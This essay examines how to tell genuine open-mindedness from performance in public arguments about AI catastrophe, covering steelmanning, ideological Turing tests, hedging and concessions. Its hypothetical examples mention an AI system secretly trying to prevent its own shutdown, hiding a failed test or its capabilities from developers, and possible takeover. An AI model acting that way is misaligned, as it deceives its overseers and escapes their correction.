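A steelman can also be condescending. Chana Messinger, commenting on JP Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), described the implied message as "I can state your views better than you can." Another commenter described repeatedly repairing an opponent's argument and refuting each version to show that nobody could save it. The commenter admitted that this is neither nice nor a search for truth, and warned that the repairs have to be good and not "a show". An audience that can't judge the repairs will be about as impressed by bad ones as by good ones.

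A third commenter asked why anyone would build a stronger version of an argument when they could look one up. In the AI debate, a commentator who steelmans a careless social media post could usually have answered a book instead. By improving the post, she can appear fair while avoiding the people who have thought hardest about the question. She may not have improved it herself, since a chatbot can now write the stronger version.

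### Should people steelman at all?

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger, a regular contributor to the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he thinks steelmanning is overrated. He grants that it is useful for brainstorming, but in most arguments he would rather people tried to learn about the subject, pass each other's ideological Turing tests ("ITT" in his title), and find their *cruxes*, the things that would change one or both of their minds. To pass, in his sense, someone must describe the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly but need not imitate their jargon.

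He mainly argues that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that someone who steelmans risks treating it as a game in which every player deserves a fair share of the points. Replacing a person's mistaken belief with a better one hides the mistake and makes their behaviour harder to understand. For example, if the leaders of an AI laboratory think they can fix a dangerous system after releasing it, an outsider who credits them with a subtler view will make worse guesses about what they will do next.

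Bensinger is more critical of charity, because people use the word both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others. He recommends correcting for one's tendency to think badly of opponents, without aiming to think well of them. The difference matters when the unflattering explanation is true. If a company opposes a safety law because the law would cost it money, a listener who assumes the best about its reasons will get them wrong.

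He also points out that "you're being uncharitable" is a convenient accusation. Anyone whose view has just been made to sound absurd can make it without offering a better reading, much as a critic can accuse any speaker of performing. Bensinger once conceded that the word's vagueness might do some good, since it lets people drop a false view by claiming they had meant the sensible version all along, but he still decided to give the word up.

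Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar case in 2016, in a comment that Bensinger reprints. He wrote that steelmanning is for cases such as reading a journalist's account of advanced AI, where the argument presented may be much worse than the experts' own. In a conversation with someone he respects, he would offer a steelman only to reveal his own assumptions, or to ask whether he could accept the conclusion for a different reason and move on. The other person might refuse because the original reason matters later. Ruth would refuse Omar's version for that reason.

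Yudkowsky apparently said something similar on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023. Addison wrote his defence of steelmanning after hearing second-hand that Yudkowsky had disclaimed it there. A commenter on Addison's post took Yudkowsky to mean that he wanted people to understand what he was saying, not to interpret it charitably.

The most direct reply to Bensinger is Zack M. Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis is usually more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and this doesn't bother him, because his time is limited and he has strong reasons to doubt that it exists. He also doesn't want his critics to have to pass a test first, since he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes.

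Steelmanning, on the other hand, seems to him to be what anyone who wants to learn does. If someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he repairs it in case the repaired version exposes a real weakness. He compares this to programming, where people often modify a colleague's suggestion before accepting it and have no special word for doing so.

Davis has a point about AI risk. Stating the whole of Yudkowsky's view accurately might take weeks of reading. An engineer who knows that one step in it is false should say so right away. Requiring the test would also favour whichever side has written more. If the best objection to a well-developed argument exists only as a remark in an interview, someone has to build the strong version, and an honest opponent may be best placed to do so.

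In a later review of his own post, Davis complained that the rationalist movement had reversed itself on steelmanning. In 2008 the rationalist writer Steven Kaas had said that if you care about producing truth, "you will fix your opponents' arguments for them." By 2017 Yudkowsky was telling people to stop, and according to Davis the justification was that Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were on record as saying so. That is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes from also gives reasons, for instance that if a person has no good argument, pretending otherwise is a falsehood. Still, on Davis's account, a member who only wanted the movement's approval would have steelmanned at first and renounced the practice later.

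Addison defends steelmanning with a more personal example, in which he dislikes dogs and a friend, seeing he is sad, tells him to get one. If he tried to pass the friend's ideological Turing test, he would think about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't move him. If he instead takes the part of the friend's argument that seems strongest to him, that a dog makes a house feel less empty, he realises that he should get a cat. He compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone else's idea, and thinks people should say when they are steelmanning. During a conversation, he recommends something closer to the ideological Turing test.

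Omar could solve much of his problem by telling the audience, "This isn't Ruth's argument, and she may not like it, but here's what would worry me about the off switch." Listeners would then get a useful argument about hospitals without a false idea of what Ruth thinks.

Davis and Addison are describing people who want to learn from an argument. An audience of non-experts needs to know whether a speaker is one of those people, and Bensinger's preference is better for that purpose. Addison says that a steelman should be the strongest version according to the person who makes it, which leaves the speaker to judge his own performance. If Ruth objects to his steelman, Addison takes this as a sign that he may have more to learn from her, but not that he has made a basic error. He also says he often stops at a steelman because passing the ideological Turing test is harder.

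Even Davis uses the test when he suspects someone's motives. If people keep misrepresenting his view, or seem to want acclaim more than truth, he asks them to restate the view in their own words. He also calls the test a crucial remedy for people who make an argument worse while believing they are improving it. He thinks anyone who needs it often should find better people to talk to. People can do that in private conversation, but a listener can't choose who appears in a public debate about AI.

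### The test as an experiment

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment. They recruited 600 people online to write about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, with 200 on each topic and equal numbers on each side. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might.

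The judges were 1,200 other people, also divided equally between the sides. Ten judges from each side read each argument and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7, without knowing which side its writer was on. An imitation passed if judges who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with arguments from their own side. Brand and colleagues rounded this average to the nearest whole point. They also tried a fixed standard, under which the judge had to answer "agree" or "strongly agree".

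| Who wrote the imitations | Passed by the other side's average | Passed by the fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 49% |
| Brexit Leavers | 64% | 46% |
| Brexit Remainers | 66% | 44% |

Vegans look very poor by the fixed standard because non-vegans were unenthusiastic about everyone's arguments, including their own side's. They gave reasons written by fellow non-vegans an average rating of 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". So by the first standard, a vegan's imitation passed even if the judge was neutral about it. Brand and colleagues leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

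People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. On veganism, under the fixed standard, 70 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed. Under the other standard, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. The gap was probably larger under the fixed standard because far more non-vegans than vegans passed it, and non-vegans have less reason to think their opponents immoral.

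Brand and colleagues had also expected people to do better if they read more about the topic or discussed it more often with people who disagreed, but they found no evidence of either. On veganism, under the fixed standard, people who did more of both did worse, though this may again reflect the difference between vegans and non-vegans. The time people reported spending doesn't show whom they read or how well they listened. Similarly, a commentator who says she has debated AI sceptics for years hasn't shown that she can describe what they think.

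LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* calls passing a sign that someone understands an opposing ideology "on a deep level". The experiment doesn't support this, but it was also much easier than the test Caplan proposed. Participants didn't have to answer questions for an hour, and the judges rated how much they agreed with a reason instead of guessing who wrote it. A bland reason can score well on agreement. In a version about AI, a sceptic could write "companies are moving too fast to be careful" and most worried people would agree, but Ruth's argument about the off switch would show much more understanding.

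The researchers also edited the arguments before the judges saw them. One participant had described vaccine opponents as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, which the researchers changed to "I think I will become magnetic". Without such changes, the judges would have known at once which arguments were imitations. In public, though, such slips help an audience recognise a speaker who has learned the other side's reasons but still despises the people who hold them.

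Brand and colleagues suspect that a person's open-mindedness varies with the topic. If they are right, a commentator who is scrupulously fair to her opponents about nuclear power may still be unable to describe what the other side thinks about AI.

A listener can apply part of the test without running an experiment. The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised people to restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." When a sceptic publishes a summary of the case for AI catastrophe, people who believe that case often respond in public, so anyone can see whether they accept the summary or say that it leaves out the central step. But they aren't neutral judges, since they know who wrote the summary and may reject an accurate one because it makes their view look bad.

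### Adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work on a question together and publish something that both sides accept. Kumar and colleagues presented their essay on anti-AI attitudes as one. The format gives each side a say in how the other describes it. If Omar drafts a sentence saying that Ruth is afraid of hospitals becoming dependent on AI, she can strike it out, and he has to rewrite it until she accepts it. By then he will know her argument, even if he was never curious about it.

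Collaborators can also look for their cruxes, and putting numbers on them makes bluffing harder. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and Omar puts it at 1 percent. They agree that it matters whether, by 2030, outside testers catch an advanced system secretly trying to prevent its own shutdown. Ruth thinks there is a 60 percent chance of this. She says her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 percent if it happened and fall to 8 percent if it didn't. Her answers are consistent, because 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 8 = 20, her original estimate. Omar thinks there is a 10 percent chance that testers will catch such a system. His estimate of catastrophe would rise to 5.5 percent if they did and fall to 0.5 percent if they didn't, which is also consistent, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

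Victor, who likes to seem open to correction, also puts the risk at 1 percent and the chance of such a discovery at 10 percent, but he says the discovery would raise his estimate to 30 percent. These numbers can't all be right, because a 10 percent chance of ending up at 30 percent contributes 3 percentage points by itself, so his present estimate should be at least 3 percent. A podcast host would probably miss this, but an opponent with a month to go through his answers is much more likely to find it.

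Even a good crux can leave much of a disagreement unsettled. If the testers catch nothing, Ruth and Omar still disagree, at 8 percent and 0.5 percent. If they catch a system, Omar's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the gap between him and Ruth widens from 19 percentage points to 22.5. Most of their disagreement must be about something else, perhaps whether people would manage to fix such a system after catching it. Finding this out would be a good result for the collaboration, even if neither had changed an estimate.

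If Ruth came down to 12 percent and Omar went up to 5, both would look open-minded, and an audience might admire them more than if they had worked for months without changing their estimates. But politeness can produce that movement as easily as evidence can. A reader can judge the change by what each of them learned and whether it was enough to justify moving.

People can fake the rest of the exercise too. Victor could choose an opponent who barely disagrees with him or is too inexperienced to catch his mistakes. Two real opponents could sign a statement such as "AI brings serious risks as well as great opportunities", which neither had ever denied. A joint statement is more informative if each signer's own allies dislike part of it. For example, Omar might sign a sentence saying that companies can't yet verify what their systems are aiming at, and Ruth might sign one saying that no current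 system could take control from people.

Few people have months to spend on this, so refusing an invitation is weak evidence against anyone. The people who accept may be unusually patient with their opponents, so the rest of either camp might not behave as well.

### Understanding a view and being right about it

Someone can understand a view very well for reasons that have little to do with open-mindedness. A lobbyist who has spent ten years defeating AI safety bills may know the arguments for them better than most supporters do. He could pass an ideological Turing test and write an excellent steelman. But he learned the arguments to defeat them, and no argument is likely to change what he recommends.

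A researcher who can't describe the case for catastrophe may still be right that it won't occur, just as Davis may be right about extrasensory perception without being able to pass as a believer. The researcher's failure matters when she claims to have considered the other side and found nothing in it, because she is relying on knowledge she doesn't have. It matters less if she can point to a specific error.

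If Ruth and Omar each pass the other's test, a listener can rule out misunderstanding as the only reason they disagree. But the test doesn't show whether the risk is closer to 1 percent or 20 percent.

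## Stated uncertainty

People who understand both sides of the argument about AI catastrophe often end up unsure who is right, and they ought to say so. But people who have never thought about it can use the same words. In a 2006 essay, *The Proper Use of Humility*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested judging professed doubt by what the doubter does next. He wrote that "to be humble is to take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors", and that admitting you are fallible and then doing nothing about it is only "boasting of your modesty".

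One of his examples is an engineer who is sure a machine won't fail and builds in a fail-safe anyway. Another is a student who double-checks the answers on a maths test. A classmate says that checking could never make him certain, so he doesn't check. He professes more doubt than the engineer or the student, but he uses it as a reason to hand in the test early and go home to play video games.

Yudkowsky distinguishes humility from modesty, which concerns a person's standing among other people. Humility would still matter to someone alone in a spacesuit, light years from Earth, who would be wise to double-check a calculation. Hazlett's false humility conceals arrogance, but the classmate may fail Yudkowsky's test just because he is lazy.

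In the AI debate, someone who thinks the danger is small but is not certain could support an emergency plan for shutting down a system that misbehaves. Someone who thinks the danger is large but is not certain could ask for rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

The test is too strict for people whose job is to report what they know. A weather forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain is useful even if she leaves her umbrella at home, because her listeners can act on the figure. A researcher's doubts can help a government in the same way, but she has to describe them in enough detail for someone else to act on, which means saying more than "I could be wrong."

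### What a speaker gains and loses by hedging

Someone who says "AI will escape human control by 2035" has more to lose if it doesn't happen than someone who says it "may". Psychologists who study communication describe this as a difference in commitment. Committed speakers accept a loss, usually of reputation, if their message turns out to be unreliable, and this gives listeners a reason to believe them. A hedge reduces the commitment, so it gives listeners less reason to believe the claim.

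*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments that tested this idea. In three of them, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one not, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice had been bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more than the confident one.

Vullioud and colleagues also found that when advice turned out to be wrong, participants lost more trust in advisers they had followed for their confidence than in advisers they had followed for their competence. Listeners therefore seem to punish people for having staked their credibility on a claim, and not only for getting it wrong. There is some evidence that they forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had good grounds for it.

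A hedge thus makes a speaker less persuasive but limits the damage to her reputation if she is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gains 10 from the audience's attention if she states a claim flatly and 6 if she hedges it, and that she loses 30 if a flat claim proves wrong and 10 if a hedged one does. If her chance of being wrong is *p*, the flat statement is worth 10 − 30*p* on average and the hedged one 6 − 10*p*. The flat statement is better only if *p* is below 20 percent, so a speaker who hedges reveals that she thinks her chance of being wrong is at least 20 percent.

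This works only if someone is likely to check the claim. If the chance of that is one in ten, the two statements are worth 10 − 3*p* and 6 − *p*, and the flat statement is better however doubtful the claim is. If the audience admires humility so much that a hedged claim is worth 11, hedging is better however certain the claim is. In both cases, listeners can't tell from the wording what the speaker believes. Claims about AI catastrophe are hard to check, so a speaker's hedges may mostly reflect what the audience likes.

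Some audiences like admissions of doubt. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha's newsletter review of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, praises the executive's intellectual honesty because he grants the strong points in opposing arguments and "concedes where he could be wrong". The review also notes that the executive repeatedly returns to the same conclusion. That may be proper, since a sound conclusion can survive many doubts, but Ojha credits him for the concessions without asking what they changed. This is only one reader's opinion, and in the experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, listeners initially favoured the confident adviser.

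*Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability* (Roddel, 2018) describes research from the University of Notre Dame suggesting that people can enjoy the benefits of confidence and escape the social penalty for overconfidence if they can plausibly deny having been overconfident. The research compared verbal with nonverbal expressions of confidence and wasn't about hedges, but a hedge looks like an easy way to get the same protection. A guest who spends an hour explaining why catastrophe is inevitable, and says once that nobody can know the future, can quote that one sentence ten years later if the catastrophe hasn't happened.

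### Disclaimers that cover everything

Writers on forums such as LessWrong often say near the top of a post how sure they are and why, sometimes under the heading "epistemic status". Eli Tyre did this in a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 post by Connor Leahy and Gabe. Tyre said his views came from talking to people in AI policy while he was evaluating grants, and that he was otherwise not closely involved. He guessed that many of these people would play down the risk of an AI takeover even if asked directly, but said he had no specific evidence for this. A reader can tell from these remarks that what Tyre heard in those conversations deserves more weight than his guess.

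Another commenter on the same post gave a 35 percent chance of doom and said the numbers were "not well considered". That caveat is useful too, because it lets readers know that the figure was not carefully calculated.

A blanket disclaimer gives readers much less information than doubt stated about a specific claim. A columnist might begin, "I'm no expert, and I could be wrong about all of this," and then write that fear of extinction is a marketing trick, that AI progress has nearly stopped and that safety laws only help big companies. His disclaimer applies equally to all three claims, so readers can't tell which one he is least sure of.

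Yudkowsky describes a conversational version of this, in which people answer every counterargument with "Well, of course I could be wrong" and carry on as before. He compares it to genuflecting. The phrase seems to respond to the objection, so the objector may feel rude pressing the point, but the speaker hasn't said whether the objection is any good. In the earlier example of 100 commentators, hedges became nearly worthless because the careless ones copied such phrases.

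### Hedging only the unwelcome claims

Yudkowsky's essay also describes a creationist who asks who can really know whether evolution is correct, and tells others to be more humble and open-minded. Yudkowsky calls this "very selective underconfidence", because the creationist applies it only to a conclusion he dislikes. Similarly, someone who buys a lottery ticket and says, "But you can't know that I'll lose," is right, but is treating a tiny doubt as a large one.

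People on either side of the AI debate can hedge mostly the claims they would rather not believe. An enthusiast might write that AI "will" cure most cancers but "might conceivably, on some speculative assumptions" deceive its makers. A pessimist might write that a superintelligent system "will" kill everyone but that current safety research "may possibly" do a little good. A reader can check an article for this pattern by underlining every "may" and "might" and seeing which claims they qualify.

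The evidence may be uneven, so the pattern doesn't prove bias. A biologist should sound more certain about whether species evolved than about how life began. The enthusiast could defend his article by showing that the evidence is much better for cures than for deception. If he can't, his hedges probably reflect only his hopes.

### Doubt as a reason to wait

A company can use doubt to avoid obeying rules, much as Yudkowsky's lazy student uses it to avoid checking his answers. Critics call it manufactured doubt when people deliberately keep a question open to delay action they would dislike. A listener can rarely prove the intention, but can often tell whether the doubt justifies the delay.

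Uncertainty doesn't by itself favour waiting. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 100. If the harm has a 5 percent chance, the rule prevents an expected loss of 5 and isn't worth having. At 20 percent, it prevents an expected loss of 20, twice its cost. In both cases a spokesman could truthfully say, "We don't know that this will ever happen." Whether to wait depends on the chance of harm and on whether better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does. A commenter on the post by Leahy and Gabe warned that everyone might die before it was clear that stopping AI development had been necessary.

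People who are honestly waiting for evidence have a reason to want it collected. Suppose an executive says that too little is known about dangerous AI systems to justify regulating them, and then opposes a law that would only make companies publish their safety tests. He may have a good objection, such as that publication would help people misuse the systems, but he can't object that too little is known, since the law would help people learn more.

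Campaigners for strict rules can also misuse doubt. If someone says that no AI system should be released until its makers are certain it is safe, but no test would satisfy him, his doubt will block every release. He should say what result would be good enough.

### Sounding less worried than one is

A hedge can also mislead people about how worried the speaker is. A policy adviser who privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent may tell a senator that it is "unlikely but worth preparing for", to avoid sounding like a crank. Her words are defensible, but the senator may take them to mean one chance in a thousand.

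Leahy and Gabe say they have met far too many people who thought it would be best to stop progress towards AGI, or human-level AI, but considered a stop infeasible. They campaigned for something more modest and hid their support for a stop in case it made them seem extreme. Although these people avoided outright falsehoods, Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because hiding a belief predictably leads others to believe something false. They add that it is lying for personal gain, since the people who do it gain influence.

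Leahy and Gabe's complaint was partly practical. Many people in AI safety had publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", companies' promises to strengthen their safeguards as their systems become more capable. According to Leahy and Gabe, some of these people privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop. As a result, others kept telling Leahy and Gabe that hardly anyone in the field agreed with them. If that account is right, non-experts who count expert opinions will also get the wrong total, because some experts have softened theirs in public.

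The post named Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often points out that the risk would be lower if everyone could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually adds that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expects it to require clearer evidence of danger. These hedges are about the policy, not his estimate of the danger.

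Other commenters denied that people in AI safety held the belief they were supposedly hiding. One thought that many of them expected well-designed rules to bring the risk below 10 percent without a general pause, and pointed out that which kind of pause would help is a hard technical question. Another agreed that people should be open about the risk of catastrophe but thought a generic pause would be bad policy. He compared pressing people to endorse one to pressing climate scientists to endorse an end to economic growth, which he thought had hurt their cause. People with these views can leave out a call to stop without deceiving anyone.

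A colleague of Christiano's objected to the accusation, saying that most people wouldn't call the behaviour lying. He also said that nobody should allege bad faith without strong evidence, because discussion becomes nearly impossible once people treat each other's words as calculated moves. Most of Leahy and Gabe's evidence came from private conversations with people they didn't name, so an outsider could check little of it.

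Tyre agreed with much of the post but disagreed about what counts as lying. He thought many people in AI policy say things they believe but omit other beliefs because they sound too strange. For example, someone might argue for regulation by warning about AI-designed bioweapons, which she fears, and never mention an AI takeover, which she also fears. Tyre would say she lied only if someone asked her directly about a takeover and her answer implied that the risk was lower than she thought.

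A statement of uncertainty may be hard to interpret even when it answers a direct question. One commenter cited a hearing at which a US senator asked about catastrophic risks from AI and Jason Matheny, who then led the research organisation RAND, replied that he didn't know. The commenter said this seemed to count as a lie by Tyre's standard if Matheny privately took such risks seriously. Another commenter watched the recording and noticed that the senator had ended by asking how fast AI was progressing and when the harder problems might arrive, which suggested that Matheny was unsure about timing. A third found the question unclear but took it to be about both apocalyptic risks and their timing, and thought Matheny had avoided answering without actively misleading the senator. The commenters disagreed about what "I don't know" referred to, which Matheny could have clarified in one more sentence.

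Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made a more tactical case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He described a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that he had a much bigger worry, which was that a superintelligent system would wipe everyone out, and that he thought this could begin within three years.

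Soares also pointed to early reactions to the book, which makes its case bluntly. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admitted the evidence was filtered. Famous people they emailed without an introduction seldom replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. He was also asking readers to pre-order the book. His evidence suggests that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but it doesn't show that blunt warnings usually work better than cautious ones.

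Soares objects when someone who thinks the chance of disaster is substantial argues only that even a tiny chance would deserve attention. He uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually cares about. He doesn't ask anyone to be rude, and he thinks a person can show this courage while telling a senator that the senator is free to disagree.

A commenter who spoke from what he called the 25 percent perspective said he couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". He thought a movement to stop it could make things much worse in many possible futures, so he would have to explain what kind of stop he meant. He compared such an announcement to leftists in Iran confidently saying that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it. Another commenter disagreed with Soares on many topics, including the claim that everyone will die, but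 liked the advice to find the position one does hold and state it without embarrassment. That commenter's own position was that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

These replies show that cautious wording can be honest, but not that it always is. One way to check is to ask what the listener would now guess the speaker believes. If the adviser thinks the risk is 25 percent and the senator guesses that her estimate is 20 or 30, her tact has done no harm. If he guesses 1 percent, she has misled him, even if everything she said was true. An interviewer can often find out what a speaker believes by asking for a number.

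### Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"

*The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Ojha reviewed, was published on 26 January 2026. In it, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists "Acknowledge uncertainty" among the principles for discussing AI risk well. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies are also the best place to see what effect his stated uncertainty has.

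Amodei's disclaimer is more specific than most. He says that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, that some or all of the risks may never materialise even if it does, and that there may be risks he hasn't considered. He could therefore be overstating or understating the danger.

He also writes that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but soon afterwards he says there is "a very strong chance" that powerful AI will arrive within the next few years. By "powerful AI" he means, roughly, systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields that can work on their own for days or weeks. The forecast is a statement about likelihood, so readers should go by it and ignore the disclaimer.

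His recommendations depend on the uncertainty to different degrees.

| Recommendation | What uncertainty does to it |
|---|---|
| Laws making AI companies disclose safety tests and problems | He would start with these because the risks are unproven, and add stricter rules if the evidence gets stronger |
| Filters that stop Anthropic's models helping to make bioweapons | Anthropic pays for them now, although an attack may never happen |
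| No sales of advanced chips to China | None from timing: he would refuse even if powerful AI were much further away |
| No attempt to stop or substantially slow AI | Almost none: he treats this as settled |

Amodei's doubts most affect his position on disclosure laws. He refers back to his disclaimer when he explains these laws, and says that Anthropic should accept costs because of a credible danger, but that governments should be slower to impose costs on companies that don't believe in it. He also wants the search for evidence to be able to show that the danger is absent. His position is quite different from that of the executive who pleads ignorance and opposes disclosure.

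Like the engineer's fail-safe, the filters are a precaution against something that may not happen. Amodei says they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, though he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. Some doubts also don't affect a recommendation. On chip policy, Amodei considers what would follow if his forecast were wrong by many years and explains why he would recommend the same thing.

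He hedges much less about slowing AI down. He calls stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he doesn't see how anyone could persuade them not to. At most, he thinks democracies could slow down slightly by using the lead they would gain from denying chips to autocracies. Much of the essay depends on this claim, since a reader who thought a slowdown possible might prefer it to most of his other proposals. Yet he doesn't say what would change his mind, such as a verified agreement between the United States and China. He criticises pessimists for mistaking a vague argument about incentives for definitive proof, but his claim that rival governments could never agree to slow down is also an argument about incentives, and he could have treated it with the same caution.

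In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accuses Amodei of understatement. He complains that Amodei speaks of "autonomy" risks instead of an AI takeover or everyone dying, which gives people who don't want to listen an easy way out. The complaint is fair about the label, because a reader who skims the headings could miss how bad the danger is. But Amodei is blunter in the section itself. He describes several ways in which an AI system might come to exterminate humanity and says that misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He doesn't say there what he thinks the probability is.

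By June, Amodei had acted on his promise to respond to evidence. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "now the risks are clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and he wanted the government to be able to block a release. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat such systems pose to computer security.

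This is better than most hedges achieve, but it is an imperfect test. In January he hadn't said how much evidence would be enough, so nobody could have predicted from the essay when he would change his position. The evidence that persuaded him was about cyberattacks, but the new rules would also cover dangers he still described as future ones.

The June essay also gives a political reason for the earlier caution. Amodei says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as disclosure laws and chip controls, and adds, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." In January he had mentioned the opposition he expected, but presented limited rules as the most constructive thing to ask for while the evidence came in. His modest proposals therefore reflected both doubt about the danger and a judgement about what politicians would accept,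 but a reader in January could easily have taken them as a measure of how worried he was.

### Three questions to ask about a hedge

A listener can learn more from a hedge by asking what exactly is uncertain, whether the truth might be better or worse than the speaker says, and what anyone should do differently as a result. A speaker who says only "I could be wrong" leaves all three questions open. Amodei answers them in the disclaimer he gives when discussing disclosure laws, but he offers nothing similar when he rejects a slowdown.

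Soares's post quotes an interviewer asking US Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. His answer stated what he was unsure about and why it mattered, so a follow-up question could have asked how he would find out whether China would agree to pause. Some of Soares's friends nevertheless thought the answer was a bad sign.

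Soares himself hedges well when he discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. He had wanted the bill to focus explicitly on the threat of extinction. In the comments he recalls warning that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would be better for the public conversation, then adds that this "could easily be hindsight bias". If he is misremembering, his advice was less shrewd than he makes it sound, so readers know not to count it as a successful prediction.

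Nobody can answer all three questions about every claim, and an article that tried would be unreadable, so it makes sense to ask them about the claims that support a recommendation. Tomas, the panellist who says "I could be wrong" out of habit, might recommend releasing a new system because it passed its safety tests. He could say, "I'm assuming the tests would catch a system that was hiding what it can do. If they wouldn't, the danger is greater than I've said, and the company should wait." This commits him to a new claim about the tests, which researchers can check, whereas a vague hedge only reduces the blame he gets if he is wrong.

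## Concessions to the other side

Besides hedging their own claims, speakers can look open-minded by conceding points to the other side. Suppose someone on the panel mentions a report that an AI system hid a failed test from its developers. Victor and Omar both think the risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent, and both reply, "That's a fair point." Victor continues, "It's worrying, and I want to acknowledge that. But these are tools, and regulating them now would be premature." Omar says, "I told you no system would do that before 2030. I'd now put the risk at 2 percent, and I'd support compulsory outside testing, which I used to oppose."

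A *deletion test* distinguishes the two replies by checking whether the speaker's conclusion, confidence or recommendation would have been different without the conceded point. Victor's reply is a *token concession* because nothing else in it depends on the failed test he concedes. Omar's is *substantive* because without the concession his estimate would still be 1 percent and he would still oppose compulsory testing.

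An author can grant a point in one sentence and write the next ten pages differently because of it. To test a concession, a reader should therefore look beyond that sentence and ask what the author would have written if she had rejected the point.

Looking only at the conclusion also isn't enough. If Ruth has two separate arguments that AI is dangerous and gives up one, she may still conclude that it is dangerous, but she should be less sure.

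### Why conceding persuades

Researchers have known for decades that granting a point to an opponent can help a speaker. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined earlier experiments that compared one-sided messages, which give only the speaker's case, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, and not significantly more credible.

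An earlier meta-analysis had found the same order of persuasiveness. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, checked this order in an experiment with 17 messages and got consistent results.

A speaker who raises an objection and then refutes it concedes very little. In these studies, speakers who made a real concession, by admitting that they had no answer to an objection, lost persuasiveness and gained no clear credit for honesty. Someone who only wants to win over an audience therefore has reason to raise the objections he can answer and leave out the rest. He will sound fairer to listeners than a speaker who ignores the other side, although he may be hiding the objection that troubles him most.

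These effects are too small to rely on in a particular speech. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to give one side or two, and concluded that the average differences were statistically significant but small. O'Keefe had earlier found no significant benefit from refuting objections in advertising, though he had few studies to go on, and it is unclear whether an AI company's essay about the dangers of AI counts as advertising.

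In a 2021 review, Hussein and Tormala place concessions among behaviours that seem to undermine a speaker's case but often strengthen it: expressing uncertainty, acknowledging mistakes, pointing out drawbacks and asking questions. They call these behaviours *acts of receptiveness* because each signals that the speaker is open to new information and opposing views. Such acts appear to persuade better when the speaker is an expert or has high status. If so, a Turing Award winner who admits a mistake about AI may gain more from it than an equally careful junior researcher who makes the same admission.

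### Learning to sound receptive

Some of the phrases that make a speaker seem open to other views are regular enough for a computer to score. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that does this. Three of the researchers, Gino, Minson and Yeomans, describe the method in a popular article, *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*. Thousands of people wrote replies to political statements they disagreed with, and thousands of others rated how engaged, receptive and open-minded each writer seemed. The raters largely agreed with one another but couldn't say which words had influenced them, so the researchers had the program find those words.

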